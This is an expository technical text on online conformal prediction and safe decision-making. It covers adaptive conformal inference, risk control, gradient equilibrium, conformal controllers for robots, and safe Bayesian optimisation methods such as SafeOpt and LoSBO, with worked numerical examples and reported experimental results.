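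In their main results, Gibbs and Candès show only four of the 12 stocks, which they chose because the fixed method clearly failed on them. These four stocks therefore can't be used to estimate how often the fixed method fails. The adaptive method performed well on all 12.

The adaptive method's local coverage also swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used the raw prediction error as the score, without dividing it by the predicted volatility. Raw errors grow in turbulent markets, so the ideal interval width keeps changing and λ must be adjusted to follow it. Dividing by the predicted volatility removes much of this variation, which leaves less for the updates to correct. A larger update step can partly compensate for a poor score.

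They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west to imitate how results arrive. With a fixed setting, coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%, varying only about as much as chance would produce.

### The miss probability in a single round

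The bound for arbitrary sequences does not limit the risk in any particular round. To analyze that risk, Gibbs and Candès assume the data come from a hidden Markov model. In this model, an unseen environment moves between states, the next state depends only on the current one, and each state has its own distribution of data. They also assume the score and the list of past scores stay fixed, and that the algorithm has run long enough for its starting level to no longer matter.

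Each state has an ideal level of λ, at which the miss probability is exactly α. Let D be the average change in this ideal level from one round to the next. Gibbs and Candès prove that

E[(miss probability − α)²] ≤ L(1 + η)D/η + Lη/2,

where L limits how quickly the miss probability changes with λ. If the past scores accurately describe every state, L is 1. The part that contains D comes from lagging behind a moving ideal, and larger steps reduce it. The other part, Lη/2, comes from the updates themselves, which move λ even when it is already right.

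With L = 1, η = 0.005 and no shift, the bound is 0.0025, whose square root is 0.05. Under the theorem, the miss probability in a round can therefore typically be 5 percentage points away from a 10% target. The bound is smallest when η = √(2D), so a step of 0.005 is best when the ideal level moves by an average of 0.0000125 per round. Faster shifts require larger steps and leave a larger error.

In the same model, the average miss rate also settles near α with high probability. The method's corrections help by making another miss less likely after each miss. Convergence is slower if the environment spends long periods in states where the method misses too often or too rarely. Gibbs and Candès do not expect their assumptions to hold exactly in practice, but they consider the results representative of how the method behaves.

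### Rolling Risk Control

Adaptive conformal inference handles only hits and misses. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended it to any bounded loss. Their method, Rolling Risk Control, uses the update

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(L_t − α),

where L_t is the loss in round t. Here λ need not be a fraction of past scores. It can be any parameter that makes the sets larger, such as the number of metres to add to each end of an interval.

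The proof again needs a condition at each extreme. Above some level M, the set must contain everything and the loss must be below α. Below some level m, the set must be empty and the loss must be above α. If every loss is between −B and B, the average loss over T rounds differs from α by at most (M − m + 4ηB)/(ηT), whatever the data.

Between the extremes, the loss may rise or fall with λ in any way. This is an advantage over the standard rule for conformal risk control, which needs a monotone loss. For example, an online method could keep the average share of false claims in medical answers at or below the target, because removing every claim brings the loss to zero. However, someone would have to check each answer before the system gives the next one.

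Rolling Risk Control also needs no separate calibration data. In each round, it measures the loss with a model that has not yet been trained on that round's outcome, then uses that outcome to update both λ and the model.

With a fixed step, λ may adjust too slowly after a sudden shift. Feldman and colleagues address this with a stretching function, which converts λ into the amount by which the interval widens. Their exponential version widens each end by e^λ − 1 when λ is positive. Increasing λ by 0.05 then moves each end out by about 0.05 at λ = 0 but by about 1.03 at λ = 3, so corrections are larger when the interval is already far from the model's original estimate. The guarantee still holds because the proof depends on λ, not on the width. Another version also depends on how far the last outcome was from the edge of the interval. On five data sets, including electricity prices and wind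 power, it gave narrower intervals than no stretching at the same 90% coverage.

Their most demanding test used video from a car. A neural network estimated the distance to the object at every pixel, and the method put an interval around each estimate. After initial training on 6,000 frames, the researchers updated both the network and λ online and measured performance on frames 8,001 to 10,000. The loss was the share of pixels whose interval missed the true distance, with a target of 20%. Average coverage was 80.00%, as intended, but the intervals averaged 18 metres, which is wide for driving.

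The average also obscured failures at the center of the image, which is often the most important part. In 17% of frames, the intervals covered no more than 60% of the pixels in a central square. Feldman and colleagues therefore added a second loss, equal to 1 for each such frame, with a target of 10%. Each loss had its own λ, updated separately, and the larger λ set the width of the intervals. Central failures fell to 9.9% of frames, and coverage of the whole image rose to 85.6%.

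The extra coverage arose because the stricter requirement determined the width. For several losses, the general theorem guarantees only that each average is at most its target plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. The theorem requires that some setting keep every loss below its target at once. The averages match all the targets exactly only under a further condition, which rules out cases where one loss requires wider intervals while another requires narrower ones.

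### Gradient equilibrium

The cancelling sum at the centre of these proofs has nothing to do with prediction sets in particular. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, showed that it applies to online gradient descent, a standard algorithm that adjusts a parameter after each round in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. If g_t is the gradient, or slope, of the loss at the current parameter θ_t, the update is θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηg_t. Adding up the updates gives

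average gradient = (θ_1 − θ_{T+1})/(ηT).

The average gradient therefore tends to zero whenever the parameter grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this condition gradient equilibrium. Its practical meaning depends on the loss. With squared error, the gradient is the prediction minus the outcome, so equilibrium means that the prediction errors average to zero. For the chemist, θ could be the width of her interval in bar. The quantile loss increases by 1 − α for each bar the interval is too narrow and by α for each bar it is too wide. Its gradient is α − e_t, so gradient descent gives the familiar update, and equilibrium means a miss rate of α.

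To keep the parameter from growing too fast, Angelopoulos and colleagues require the loss to be restorative. This means that once the parameter is far enough from zero, gradient updates must not point away from zero. In one dimension, if the gradients are bounded and this distance is fixed, the average gradient shrinks as 1/T. With several parameters, the updates can move at right angles to the line back to zero and spiral slowly outwards. The bound on the average gradient then shrinks only as 1/√T, unless the loss pulls the parameters back more strongly.

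Most research on online learning aims for low regret instead. Regret is the difference between the algorithm's total loss and that of the best fixed parameter chosen in hindsight. Low regret does not imply the right miss rate. Suppose the model's error is 1 bar in every round, and the chemist uses widths of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Each interval is only slightly too narrow, so her average quantile loss and average regret tend to zero, even though every interval misses. Conversely, she could repeatedly use a width of 5 bar for nine rounds and zero for the tenth. Her miss rate would be exactly 10%, but her regret would keep growing because a constant width of 1 bar would have had no loss. Someone with a limit on violations needs gradient equilibrium, while low regret suggests that the widths are close to the model's errors.

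### The link to Blackwell approachability

Although the two goals differ, algorithms for one can solve the other. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) proves this using a game theory problem that David Blackwell studied in 1956. In each round of Blackwell's game, a player and an opponent choose actions, and the result is a vector (a list of numbers). The player wants the average of these vectors to approach a target set, whatever the opponent does.

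In Blackwell's strategy, the player finds the direction from the target set to the current average, then chooses an action that keeps the next result on the target's side of a boundary perpendicular to that direction, whatever the opponent does. If such an action exists for every direction, the average's distance to the target shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. If the target set is closed and convex, the player can succeed only if this condition holds.

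For prediction sets, the result of a round is e_t − α and the target is zero. After too many misses, the player needs an action that guarantees a hit, such as predicting the set of all outcomes. After too few, the player can predict the empty set, which guarantees a miss. A user who only wants to limit violations doesn't need the empty set but still needs an action that is certain to be safe, because if every available action could fail, an adversary could cause a failure in every round. Any method with the same guarantee against such an adversary therefore needs the safe setting in the proof of adaptive conformal inference.

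To turn a gradient-equilibrium problem into Blackwell's game, Lee and colleagues use the negative gradient as the result and zero as the target. When Blackwell's strategy selects a direction, they choose a parameter far enough in that direction for a restorative loss to push it back. The required distance is unknown, so the algorithm increases the distance over time and makes only a limited number of mistakes. For the reverse conversion, they use a gradient-equilibrium algorithm to choose the directions in Blackwell's game. Neither conversion slows convergence by more than a constant factor.

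Earlier research had connected Blackwell's game with regret minimisation, so algorithms can now be converted between all three problems. Lee and colleagues used this to derive gradient-equilibrium methods whose errors are smaller when the gradients are predictable, and others with guarantees over shorter stretches of time. They also derived regret-minimising algorithms that need no tuned step size. Each conversion changes how the algorithm chooses its parameters, so an ordinary low-regret algorithm still doesn't guarantee a miss rate unless it is converted.

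## Calibrating decisions directly instead of prediction sets

Engineers often turn prediction sets into safe decisions by allowing only actions that would be safe for every outcome in the set. Such an action can be unsafe only when the set misses the true outcome, so a limit on how often the set misses also limits how often safety is violated. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used this approach to steer a simulated drone away from a thrown frisbee. They predicted the frisbee's path, used adaptive conformal inference to draw a region around each predicted position, and planned a route that stayed outside the regions.

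When the planner could find a route, the drone avoided the frisbee at least 99% of the time. But the planner found a route in only 81% to 84% of simulations, compared with 87% to 98% with two other ways of estimating uncertainty. When the step size was too large, the regions sometimes grew suddenly and left no route outside them. Dixit and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that a route always exists, so it does not cover these cases.

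Sets can also make an agent too cautious because every miss widens them, even one that made no difference to the decision. Suppose the chemist's model predicts a margin of 2 bar and she measures 5 bar. Her interval missed, so the next one will be wider, although the setting was safer than she expected. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem for a robot crossing a crowd. If its model mispredicts the path of someone far away, the robot widens the regions around everyone and may find no way through. The paper proposes dropping the sets and adjusting the decision rule directly, using the loss from each decision.

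### The conformal controller

A conformal controller uses the Rolling Risk Control update, λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(L_t − α), to adjust a parameter λ that determines the action rather than the size of a prediction set. For a robot, λ could be the weight on keeping away from people. The loss L_t is scaled between 0 and 1.

In place of a set that contains every outcome, Lekeufack and colleagues require the decision rules to be eventually safe. This means that there is a caution level λ_safe and a number of rounds K such that, if λ stays at or above λ_safe for K rounds in a row, the average loss over those rounds is at most α, whatever happens. If λ starts no higher than λ_safe + η, then after any t ≥ K rounds

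average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ_1)/η + K)/t.

As in adaptive conformal inference, adding up the updates shows that the average loss exceeds α by exactly (λ_{t+1} − λ_1)/(ηt). We still need to show that λ never rises above λ_safe + Kη. Suppose it does, and consider the first round when this happens. Each update raises λ by less than η, so λ was above λ_safe throughout the previous K rounds. Eventual safety then means that the average loss over those rounds was at most α, so the K updates together cannot have raised λ. Therefore λ was already above the limit K rounds earlier, which is a contradiction.

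Earlier proofs required K = 1, meaning that a cautious enough setting had to work immediately. A moving robot needs time to brake or turn, so it may incur losses for several rounds after λ reaches λ_safe. K must be large enough that these losses average no more than the target over K rounds. If the robot has a loss of 1 in each of 3 braking rounds and none afterwards, a target of 0.05 needs K = 60, because 3/60 = 0.05. With λ_1 = 0, λ_safe = 1 and η = 0.1, the average loss after t rounds is then at most 0.05 + 70/t, which is 0.12 after 1,000 rounds and 0.057 after 10,000. If the robot could stop instantly, K would be 1 and the bound after 1,000 rounds would be 0.061.

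The theorem does not guarantee that the actions are useful. Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that uses conformal risk control, but a robot's designers would have to simulate routes the robot never took. The online version needs only the loss that occurred.

### Tests on a robot, a factory and a trader

The main test put a virtual robot into the Stanford Drone Dataset, overhead videos of people on a university campus, where it had to cross a busy area to reach a goal. The robot planned each route by weighing distance to the goal against distance from pedestrians' predicted positions, with λ as the weight on avoiding pedestrians. The loss was the negative of the robot's distance to the nearest person, and the target required that distance to average at least 2 metres. Lekeufack and colleagues compared the controller with two planners that kept λ fixed and with the set-based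 planner of Dixit and colleagues.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal (s) | Collided | Closest distance (m) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 | yes | 0.16 | 4.06 |
| Prediction sets | 0 | 27.2 | yes | 0.08 | 5.20 |
| Prediction sets | 0.01 | 26.7 | yes | 0.80 | 4.58 |
| Prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 | yes | 0.79 | 4.77 |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 | yes | 0.61 | 3.30 |
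| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 | no | 1.14 | 3.79 |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 | no | 1.12 | 3.99 |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 | no | 1.27 | 3.60 |
| Always very cautious | – | never arrived | no | 2.27 | 6.29 |

With a step size of 100 or more, the controller reached the goal faster than the set-based planner and without colliding. The set-based planner collided either because its regions adapted too slowly or because they grew so large that the robot stopped and people walked into it. The second kind of collision is partly due to the test setup, since the pedestrians are recordings and cannot step aside for a virtual robot.

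At a step size of 50, the controller raised λ too slowly as people approached, and the robot collided. Its average distance was still 3.3 metres, so it met the target. Even the planner that ignored people met it, averaging 4.06 metres. Average distance is a poor measure of collision risk because a long time far from everyone can make up for a moment of contact. Safer actions can similarly make up for a risky one in an average, a problem that *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses.

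If the designers used collisions as the loss instead, the bound would limit collisions, but λ would rise only after the robot had hit someone. A loss of 1 whenever the robot came within a metre of a person would raise λ earlier and limit how often the robot got that close. The test used one video with a single start and goal, so it cannot show how often any of these planners would collide.

In the factory simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and a slower belt was more cautious. At speed v, between 0 and 1, the robot attempted an average of 10√v grasps per round, and each grasp failed with probability 0.2v. Limiting failures to 5% required a speed of about 0.25, which the controller was not given. The controller's failure rate, averaged over 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds, never exceeded 5%, and it performed as well as a benchmark that was given the right speed. Two standard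 trial-and-error algorithms, one maximising successful grasps and the other minimising failures, exceeded the limit.

The trading agent had a loss limit of 25% a year, which counted every losing hour without subtracting gains. Each hour it bought a simulated share if its predicted interval for the next return was entirely above zero, bet on a fall if the interval was entirely below zero, and otherwise did nothing. Greater caution widened the interval, so the agent traded less often. At the simulated volatility, trading every hour would produce losses of about 335% a year, so the agent had to avoid trading in most hours.

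The controller kept losses within the limit with both a useful predictor and one whose forecasts were negatively correlated with returns. With the useful predictor, it earned more than every other method except trading on every forecast, which exceeded the limit. Adaptive conformal inference with 90% coverage kept losses far below the limit but missed potential gains. The factory and trading simulations kept conditions fixed throughout, so they do not test whether the controller can adapt to change.

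### Avoiding other agents with control barrier functions

Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, applied the same idea to robots that cannot communicate with the agents around them. They use a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive when the robot is a safe distance from another agent. The robot stays safe if its controls always satisfy

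dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0,

where a is a positive constant. This lets h fall while it is large but not once it reaches zero.

The robot cannot check this condition exactly, because dh/dt depends on the other agent's motion. Huriot and Sibai therefore use predicted motion and require the left side to be at least λ instead of zero. Among the controls that satisfy this modified condition for every nearby agent, the robot chooses the one closest to what it would otherwise have done. Once its sensors record the true paths, the loss is the largest amount by which the modified condition was looser than the true one, across all agents and moments. A negative loss means that the modified condition was too strict throughout.

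If prediction errors are bounded, a large enough margin λ makes up for the worst possible error immediately, so the controller is eventually safe with K = 1. The proof also assumes that the robot always has a control that satisfies the condition. In one scene, this assumption failed at some moments when the step size was above 1.

The theorem limits the average loss, and Huriot and Sibai state that it does not guarantee collision avoidance. In one scene from the Stanford videos, the robot was in collision for 14 frames without adaptation. Target losses of −0.2 and −0.4 reduced this to zero but lengthened the trip from 13.9 to 19.2 seconds. A target of 0.4 loosened the condition and led to 18 collision frames. Even with perfect predictions and no adaptation there were 13, because the robot did not follow its planned velocity exactly. In another scene, a target of −0.25 made the condition stricter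 than necessary on average, but the best setting still had 2 collision frames, down from 13.

### The case for keeping sets

Some agents have good reason to use prediction sets. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) showed that valid prediction sets contain all the information an agent needs to minimise its value at risk, the level that its loss exceeds with at most a chosen probability. In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) instead used sets to minimise expected loss, allowing for a limited probability that the outcome falls outside the set.

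In December 2026, Wang, Zhou and Dobriban extended this work to sequential decisions in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*. They argue that acting directly on a model's probabilities is fragile. Suppose flood protection costs 0.10 and an unprotected flood costs 1. Someone who trusts the model will buy protection whenever it predicts a flood probability above 10%. If the model predicts 15% and the true probability is 5%, they pay 0.10 to avoid an expected loss of 0.05.

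Their method, Decision-Aware Online Conformal Prediction, repeats four steps.

1. Form 29 candidate sets of outcomes by applying different cutoffs to the model's probabilities. The cutoffs come from past scores, plus an offset common to all the sets.
2. For each set, find the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The worst case limits the probability of each outcome outside the set to an estimate corrected from past results.
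3. Use the set and action with the lowest estimated loss.
4. Raise the offset if the set missed the outcome, which enlarges future sets, and lower it otherwise.

Wang and colleagues run two versions, one that estimates the loss in step 3 from the model's probabilities and one that uses the worst-case loss from step 2. In each round they choose at random between the two versions' actions, favouring the version with the lower past loss.

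The offset follows the adaptive conformal inference update, so the miss rate approaches its target on every sequence of outcomes. With immediate feedback, α = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the gap between the two is at most 20.9/T after T rounds, or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. This guarantee applies to the sets from the version that uses the model's probabilities, even when the action comes from the other version.

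The guarantees for decisions are weaker. With immediate feedback, the combined method's total expected loss can exceed that of the better version by an amount that grows no faster than √T. Its regret against the best action under the true probabilities depends on the model's errors and on whether any candidate set leads to that action.

This regret can grow in proportion to T even when the model is exact. Wang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes that have probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%. A bold action has a loss of 2 if the 10% outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.2. A cautious action always has a loss of 1. The method adds outcomes to its sets in order of probability, so a set without the 10% outcome misses at least 15% of the time. To keep the miss rate at 10%, the sets must include that outcome in at least a third of rounds. In those rounds the worst-case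 rule picks the cautious action, even though the bold action has a lower expected loss, so the long-run average loss is at least about 0.27 higher than necessary.

The experiments covered price spikes in the South Australian electricity market, complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, air pollution in Beijing and flooding on the Mississippi. In the main comparison, a unit of missing protection added nine times as much loss as a unit of unnecessary protection. The table shows the average loss relative to the best action in hindsight. Direct Loss Adaptation is a baseline that doesn't use prediction sets and instead corrects the predicted loss of each action using past errors.

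| Data | Model's probabilities alone | Direct Loss Adaptation | Adaptive conformal inference | Decision-Aware Online Conformal Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.094 | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.055 |
| Complaints | 0.244 | 0.207 | 0.212 | 0.202 |
| Beijing | 2.852 | 2.823 | 3.248 | 2.749 |
| Flooding | 0.834 | 0.823 | 2.849 | 0.769 |

The new method had the lowest loss on all four data sets, and its coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target. Its advantage over Direct Loss Adaptation was only 3% to 10% and was statistically significant only on the electricity and complaints data. When the loss weighted missing protection three times as heavily as unnecessary protection, instead of nine times, both methods without prediction sets did slightly better on the Beijing data.

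Most of the improvement over adaptive conformal inference came from changing the rule for choosing actions. When Wang and colleagues kept the old sets and replaced only this rule, loss fell by 5% to 73%. These results are stronger evidence for correcting probabilities with past outcomes than for using prediction sets. The comparison did not include a conformal controller, which aims to keep loss below a chosen limit. Decision-Aware Online Conformal Prediction instead aims for the lowest loss it can find, without enforcing a limit.

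### Paying to observe the state

An agent may also be able to reduce its uncertainty before acting. *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing* (Talli, Popovski and Simeone, 2026) considers an agent in a data centre that controls a distant robot. The agent can either query the robot's current state, which uses resources, or rely on an estimate. It first finds the action that looks best under the estimate. An outage is a round in which that action would be worse than the best available one by more than a set tolerance. The method controls the missed query error, which is the share of outages in which the agent does not query the state.

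The agent checks whenever its estimated probability of an outage reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, it still checks at random with probability ρ, since otherwise it would never discover the outages it failed to predict. If a random check reveals an outage, the threshold falls by η(1 − ρ − α)/ρ, so the agent checks more often. After an outage the agent predicted, the threshold rises by ηα. With ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the threshold falls by 6η or rises by 0.3η. Dividing by ρ makes up for the nine in ten unpredicted outages that the agent never sees.

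With probability at least 1 − δ over the random checks, the missed query error is at most α plus a term that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of outages. This holds for any sequence of states and any method of estimating them. With ρ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 9 percentage points after 10,000 outages but 32 points after 1,000, so the guarantee takes a long time to become useful when outages are rare.

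In a simulation with 30 states and a target missed query error of 0.3, the method met the target over 100,000 steps whether the estimates were accurate, overconfident or underconfident. An agent trained from scratch to check at about the same rate had a missed query error of up to 0.4. Overconfident estimates led to riskier candidate actions, which the method offset with more checks. How often the agent takes a bad action also depends on how often its candidate action would cause an outage. If it would do so in 20% of rounds, a missed query error of 0.3 means a bad action in 6% of rounds.

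## Safe Bayesian optimisation with SafeOpt and the assumption it needs

The conformal controllers above adjust their caution in response to their own losses, so they need to incur some. A chemist tuning a reactor may prefer no safety violations at all. SafeOpt, a Bayesian optimisation method introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, guarantees this with high probability, but only if she knows a limit on how irregularly the reactor's safety margin can vary with its settings.

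Zhang and colleagues describe the problem using two unknown functions. For the chemist, the objective f(x) is the yield at setting x, and the constraint q(x) is the pressure margin, so a setting is safe if q(x) ≥ 0. Each trial gives her a possibly noisy reading of both.

### The Gaussian process model

Bayesian optimisation usually models an unknown function as a Gaussian process, which treats the function's values at any group of inputs as one draw from a joint normal distribution. A kernel κ(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is κ(x, x′) = exp(−h(x − x′)²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the inputs move apart. If the model starts with a mean of zero everywhere, the trials change its mean m and standard deviation s at x to

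m(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s(x)² = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

Here y is the vector of measurements, k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and the inputs already tried, K is the matrix of covariances among those inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

Suppose the chemist varies only the temperature, measures the margin exactly and sets h to 1/400. Her one trial so far, at 150 °C, had a margin of 2 bar. The formulas then reduce to m = 2κ and s = √(1 − κ²), where κ is the covariance between the margin at a given temperature and the margin at 150 °C.

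| Temperature (°C) | κ | Mean (bar) | Standard deviation (bar) | Mean minus 2 standard deviations (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 0.94 | 1.88 | 0.34 | 1.19 |
| 160 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 170 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.93 | −1.12 |

Under the model, the true margin at any one temperature has about a 95% probability of being within 2 standard deviations of the mean. But the reactor may not behave like a draw from her Gaussian process, and Zhang and colleagues stress that this probability is not guaranteed if the model is wrong.

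### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt keeps one Gaussian process for f and another for q. It lowers or raises an estimate by β standard deviations, where β is the width multiplier. Each round has five steps.

1. Update both models with the latest measurements.
2. Form the safe set from every input where the lowered estimate of q, m(x) − βs(x), is at least 0. Add the seed set, which contains the inputs known to be safe from the start.
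3. Find the possible optimisers. These are the safe inputs whose raised estimate of f is at least as high as the best lowered estimate of f in the safe set.
4. Find the possible expanders. These are the safe inputs that would enlarge the safe set if a trial there found q at its raised estimate.
5. Among the possible optimisers and expanders, try the input with the greatest uncertainty about f or q.

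After the last round, SafeOpt recommends the safe input with the highest lowered estimate of f.

With β = 2, the chemist's safe set runs from about 138 to 162 °C. A trial at 160 °C could expand it, because if the margin there matched the raised estimate of 2.8 bar, 170 °C would count as safe. If she measures a margin of 1.2 bar instead, the upper end of the set still rises, but only to about 166 °C.

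This gradual expansion limits what the search can find. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the goal as finding the optimum within the largest safe set reachable from the seed. If a band of dangerous temperatures separates the chemist's seed from a better region, she will probably never reach that region.

The original algorithm also used a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the function can change, to extend the safe set from inputs already in it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) dropped this constant and took the safe set directly from the Gaussian process, as in the steps above. That version became popular in robotics, although it lacks the original's guarantee of exploring the whole reachable region.

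### The guarantee and the norm bound

SafeOpt's safety depends on the norm of q, written ‖q‖, which measures the function's size and irregularity relative to the kernel. SafeOpt assumes that q is a sum of copies of the kernel, each centred at some input x_i and multiplied by a coefficient a_i. The norm is then given by

‖q‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j κ(x_i, x_j).

For example, the chemist's mean after one trial was a single copy of the kernel with a coefficient of 2, so its norm is 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the norm, for common kernels, as a generalised energy that penalises rapid variation. A tall function has a large norm, and so does a low one with sharp dips.

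The norm limits how wrong the model can be. Every function of this kind satisfies |q(x)| ≤ ‖q‖√κ(x, x). Before any trials, the model's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is √κ(x, x), so its error is at most ‖q‖ standard deviations. The same holds after any number of exact measurements:

|q(x) − m(x)| ≤ ‖q‖ s(x).

If the chemist knows an upper bound B on ‖q‖, she can set β = B. The lowered estimate then never exceeds the true margin, so every setting in the safe set really is safe.

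Noise can also push the mean away from the truth, so the multiplier must be larger:

β_{t+1} = B + 4σ√(γ_t + 1 − ln δ).

The term γ_t is the most information that any t measurements could give about q under the model, and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. With this choice of β, the whole search contains no unsafe trial with probability at least 1 − δ. For B = 5, σ = 0.1, γ_t = 3 and δ = 0.1, β is 6.0, of which B contributes 5.

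The chemist cannot determine B from her data, because measurements can show that a bound is too low but never that it is high enough. The smallest norm of any function that fits her two exact measurements, 2 bar at 150 °C and 1.2 bar at 160 °C, is 2.08, which rules out B = 2, the value that β = 2 implied. But a function with a norm of about 5.7 also fits both measurements, and its margin is −0.5 bar at 165 °C, a setting that she would count as safe with β = 2. Further trials can raise the lower limit on the norm, but the function could always dip more sharply between the settings she has tried.

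Choosing a huge B is impractical because it leaves little room to explore. After the single trial at 150 °C, B = 2 allowed the chemist to move 11.8 degrees in either direction, while B = 10 would have allowed only 2.8. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no realistic case in which engineering knowledge yields a numerical bound on the norm, so they argue that users have no good way to judge which values of B are conservative.

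### Shortcuts that void the guarantee

The formula for β often gives values too large to be useful. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The safety proof no longer applies after this change, and they tested whether the change also causes safety violations.

One test used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 simulated sets of noisy measurements for each. With β = 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases on average, and the rate varied greatly between functions. A second test ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with 20 trials per run. In these runs, safety meant keeping the objective itself above a threshold. Final performance is how far the objective exceeds that threshold at the input the model rated best,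 as a share of the greatest possible excess.

| Method | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
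| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The rule of thumb caused a violation in about one run in 25 on average, but in more than one in four for the worst function. The guarantee is meant to hold for each function separately, so the worst function's rate is the relevant one. With B = 2.5 and δ = 0.01, the average violation rate was 0.859%, below the 1% that δ allows, but one function had a rate of 13.38%. The correct bound eliminated all violations, but 30% of runs never got started.

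The three rows that specify B use the first remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Real-β-SafeOpt. It replaces the worst-case term γ_t with a quantity computed from the inputs actually tried:

β_t = B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ),

where R limits the spread of the noise and λ is the noise variance used in the model. This makes the proven multiplier small enough to use in some problems, but the user must still supply B. She also needs the right kernel. In another test, the method violated the constraint when its kernel had a length scale four times too long, which made the model expect a smoother function than the real one.

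LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, removes the norm from the safety rule altogether. It needs a limit L on the slope of q and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring y at one input, it adds to the safe set every input at distance d for which

y − E − Ld ≥ 0.

The true value at the measured input is at least y − E and falls by at most L per unit of distance, so the new inputs are certain to be safe. If the chemist measures a margin of 2 bar at 150 °C with an error of at most 0.1 bar, and the margin can fall by at most 0.15 bar per degree, she can go as far as 162.6 °C. The Gaussian process now only guides the search, so she can choose the β that works best without affecting safety.

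A slope limit is easier to interpret than a norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. But it is still an assumption about a function nobody has fully observed, and any experiments used to estimate it must themselves be safe. In their tests, they calculated the slope limit L from the true function and added 10%, so LoSBO's results assume a better limit than many users will have. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores the whole reachable region, and they suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases.

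### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the norm in the safety rule but estimates it instead of relying on the user's guess. In each round, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, allowing for noise. Each function is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, with some coefficients fixed by the measurements and the rest drawn at random. The algorithm then discards some of the functions with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network supplies a minimum value for B as an extra precaution, but the proof does not rely on it.

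The number of functions the algorithm may discard comes from the scenario approach, a theory of how well a limit that holds for random samples will hold for a new draw. In the experiments, Tokmak and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that B would exceed the true norm with a probability of at least 90%, which allowed the algorithm to discard just under 80 of the 1,000 functions. Combining this 90% with δ = 0.01 for the measurement noise gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, that every trial is safe. A user who needs more certainty must discard fewer functions and accept a larger B.

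The theorem assumes that the true function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function's distribution is unknown, so in practice their random functions impose a prior belief about q. The user must trust a procedure for generating functions instead of guessing a single number. The procedure can at least use new measurements, and it allowed norms of up to 500 in the experiments. An earlier version of the method, *PACSBO* (2024), assumed instead that the random functions' norms would exceed the true one on average, which is harder to interpret.

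In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm only twice. However, these functions were also random sums of kernel copies, which favours the method. On another artificial function, with a norm of 5, SafeOpt violated the constraint with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in time with B = 25. The new algorithm found the optimum without violating the constraint. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials without a violation.

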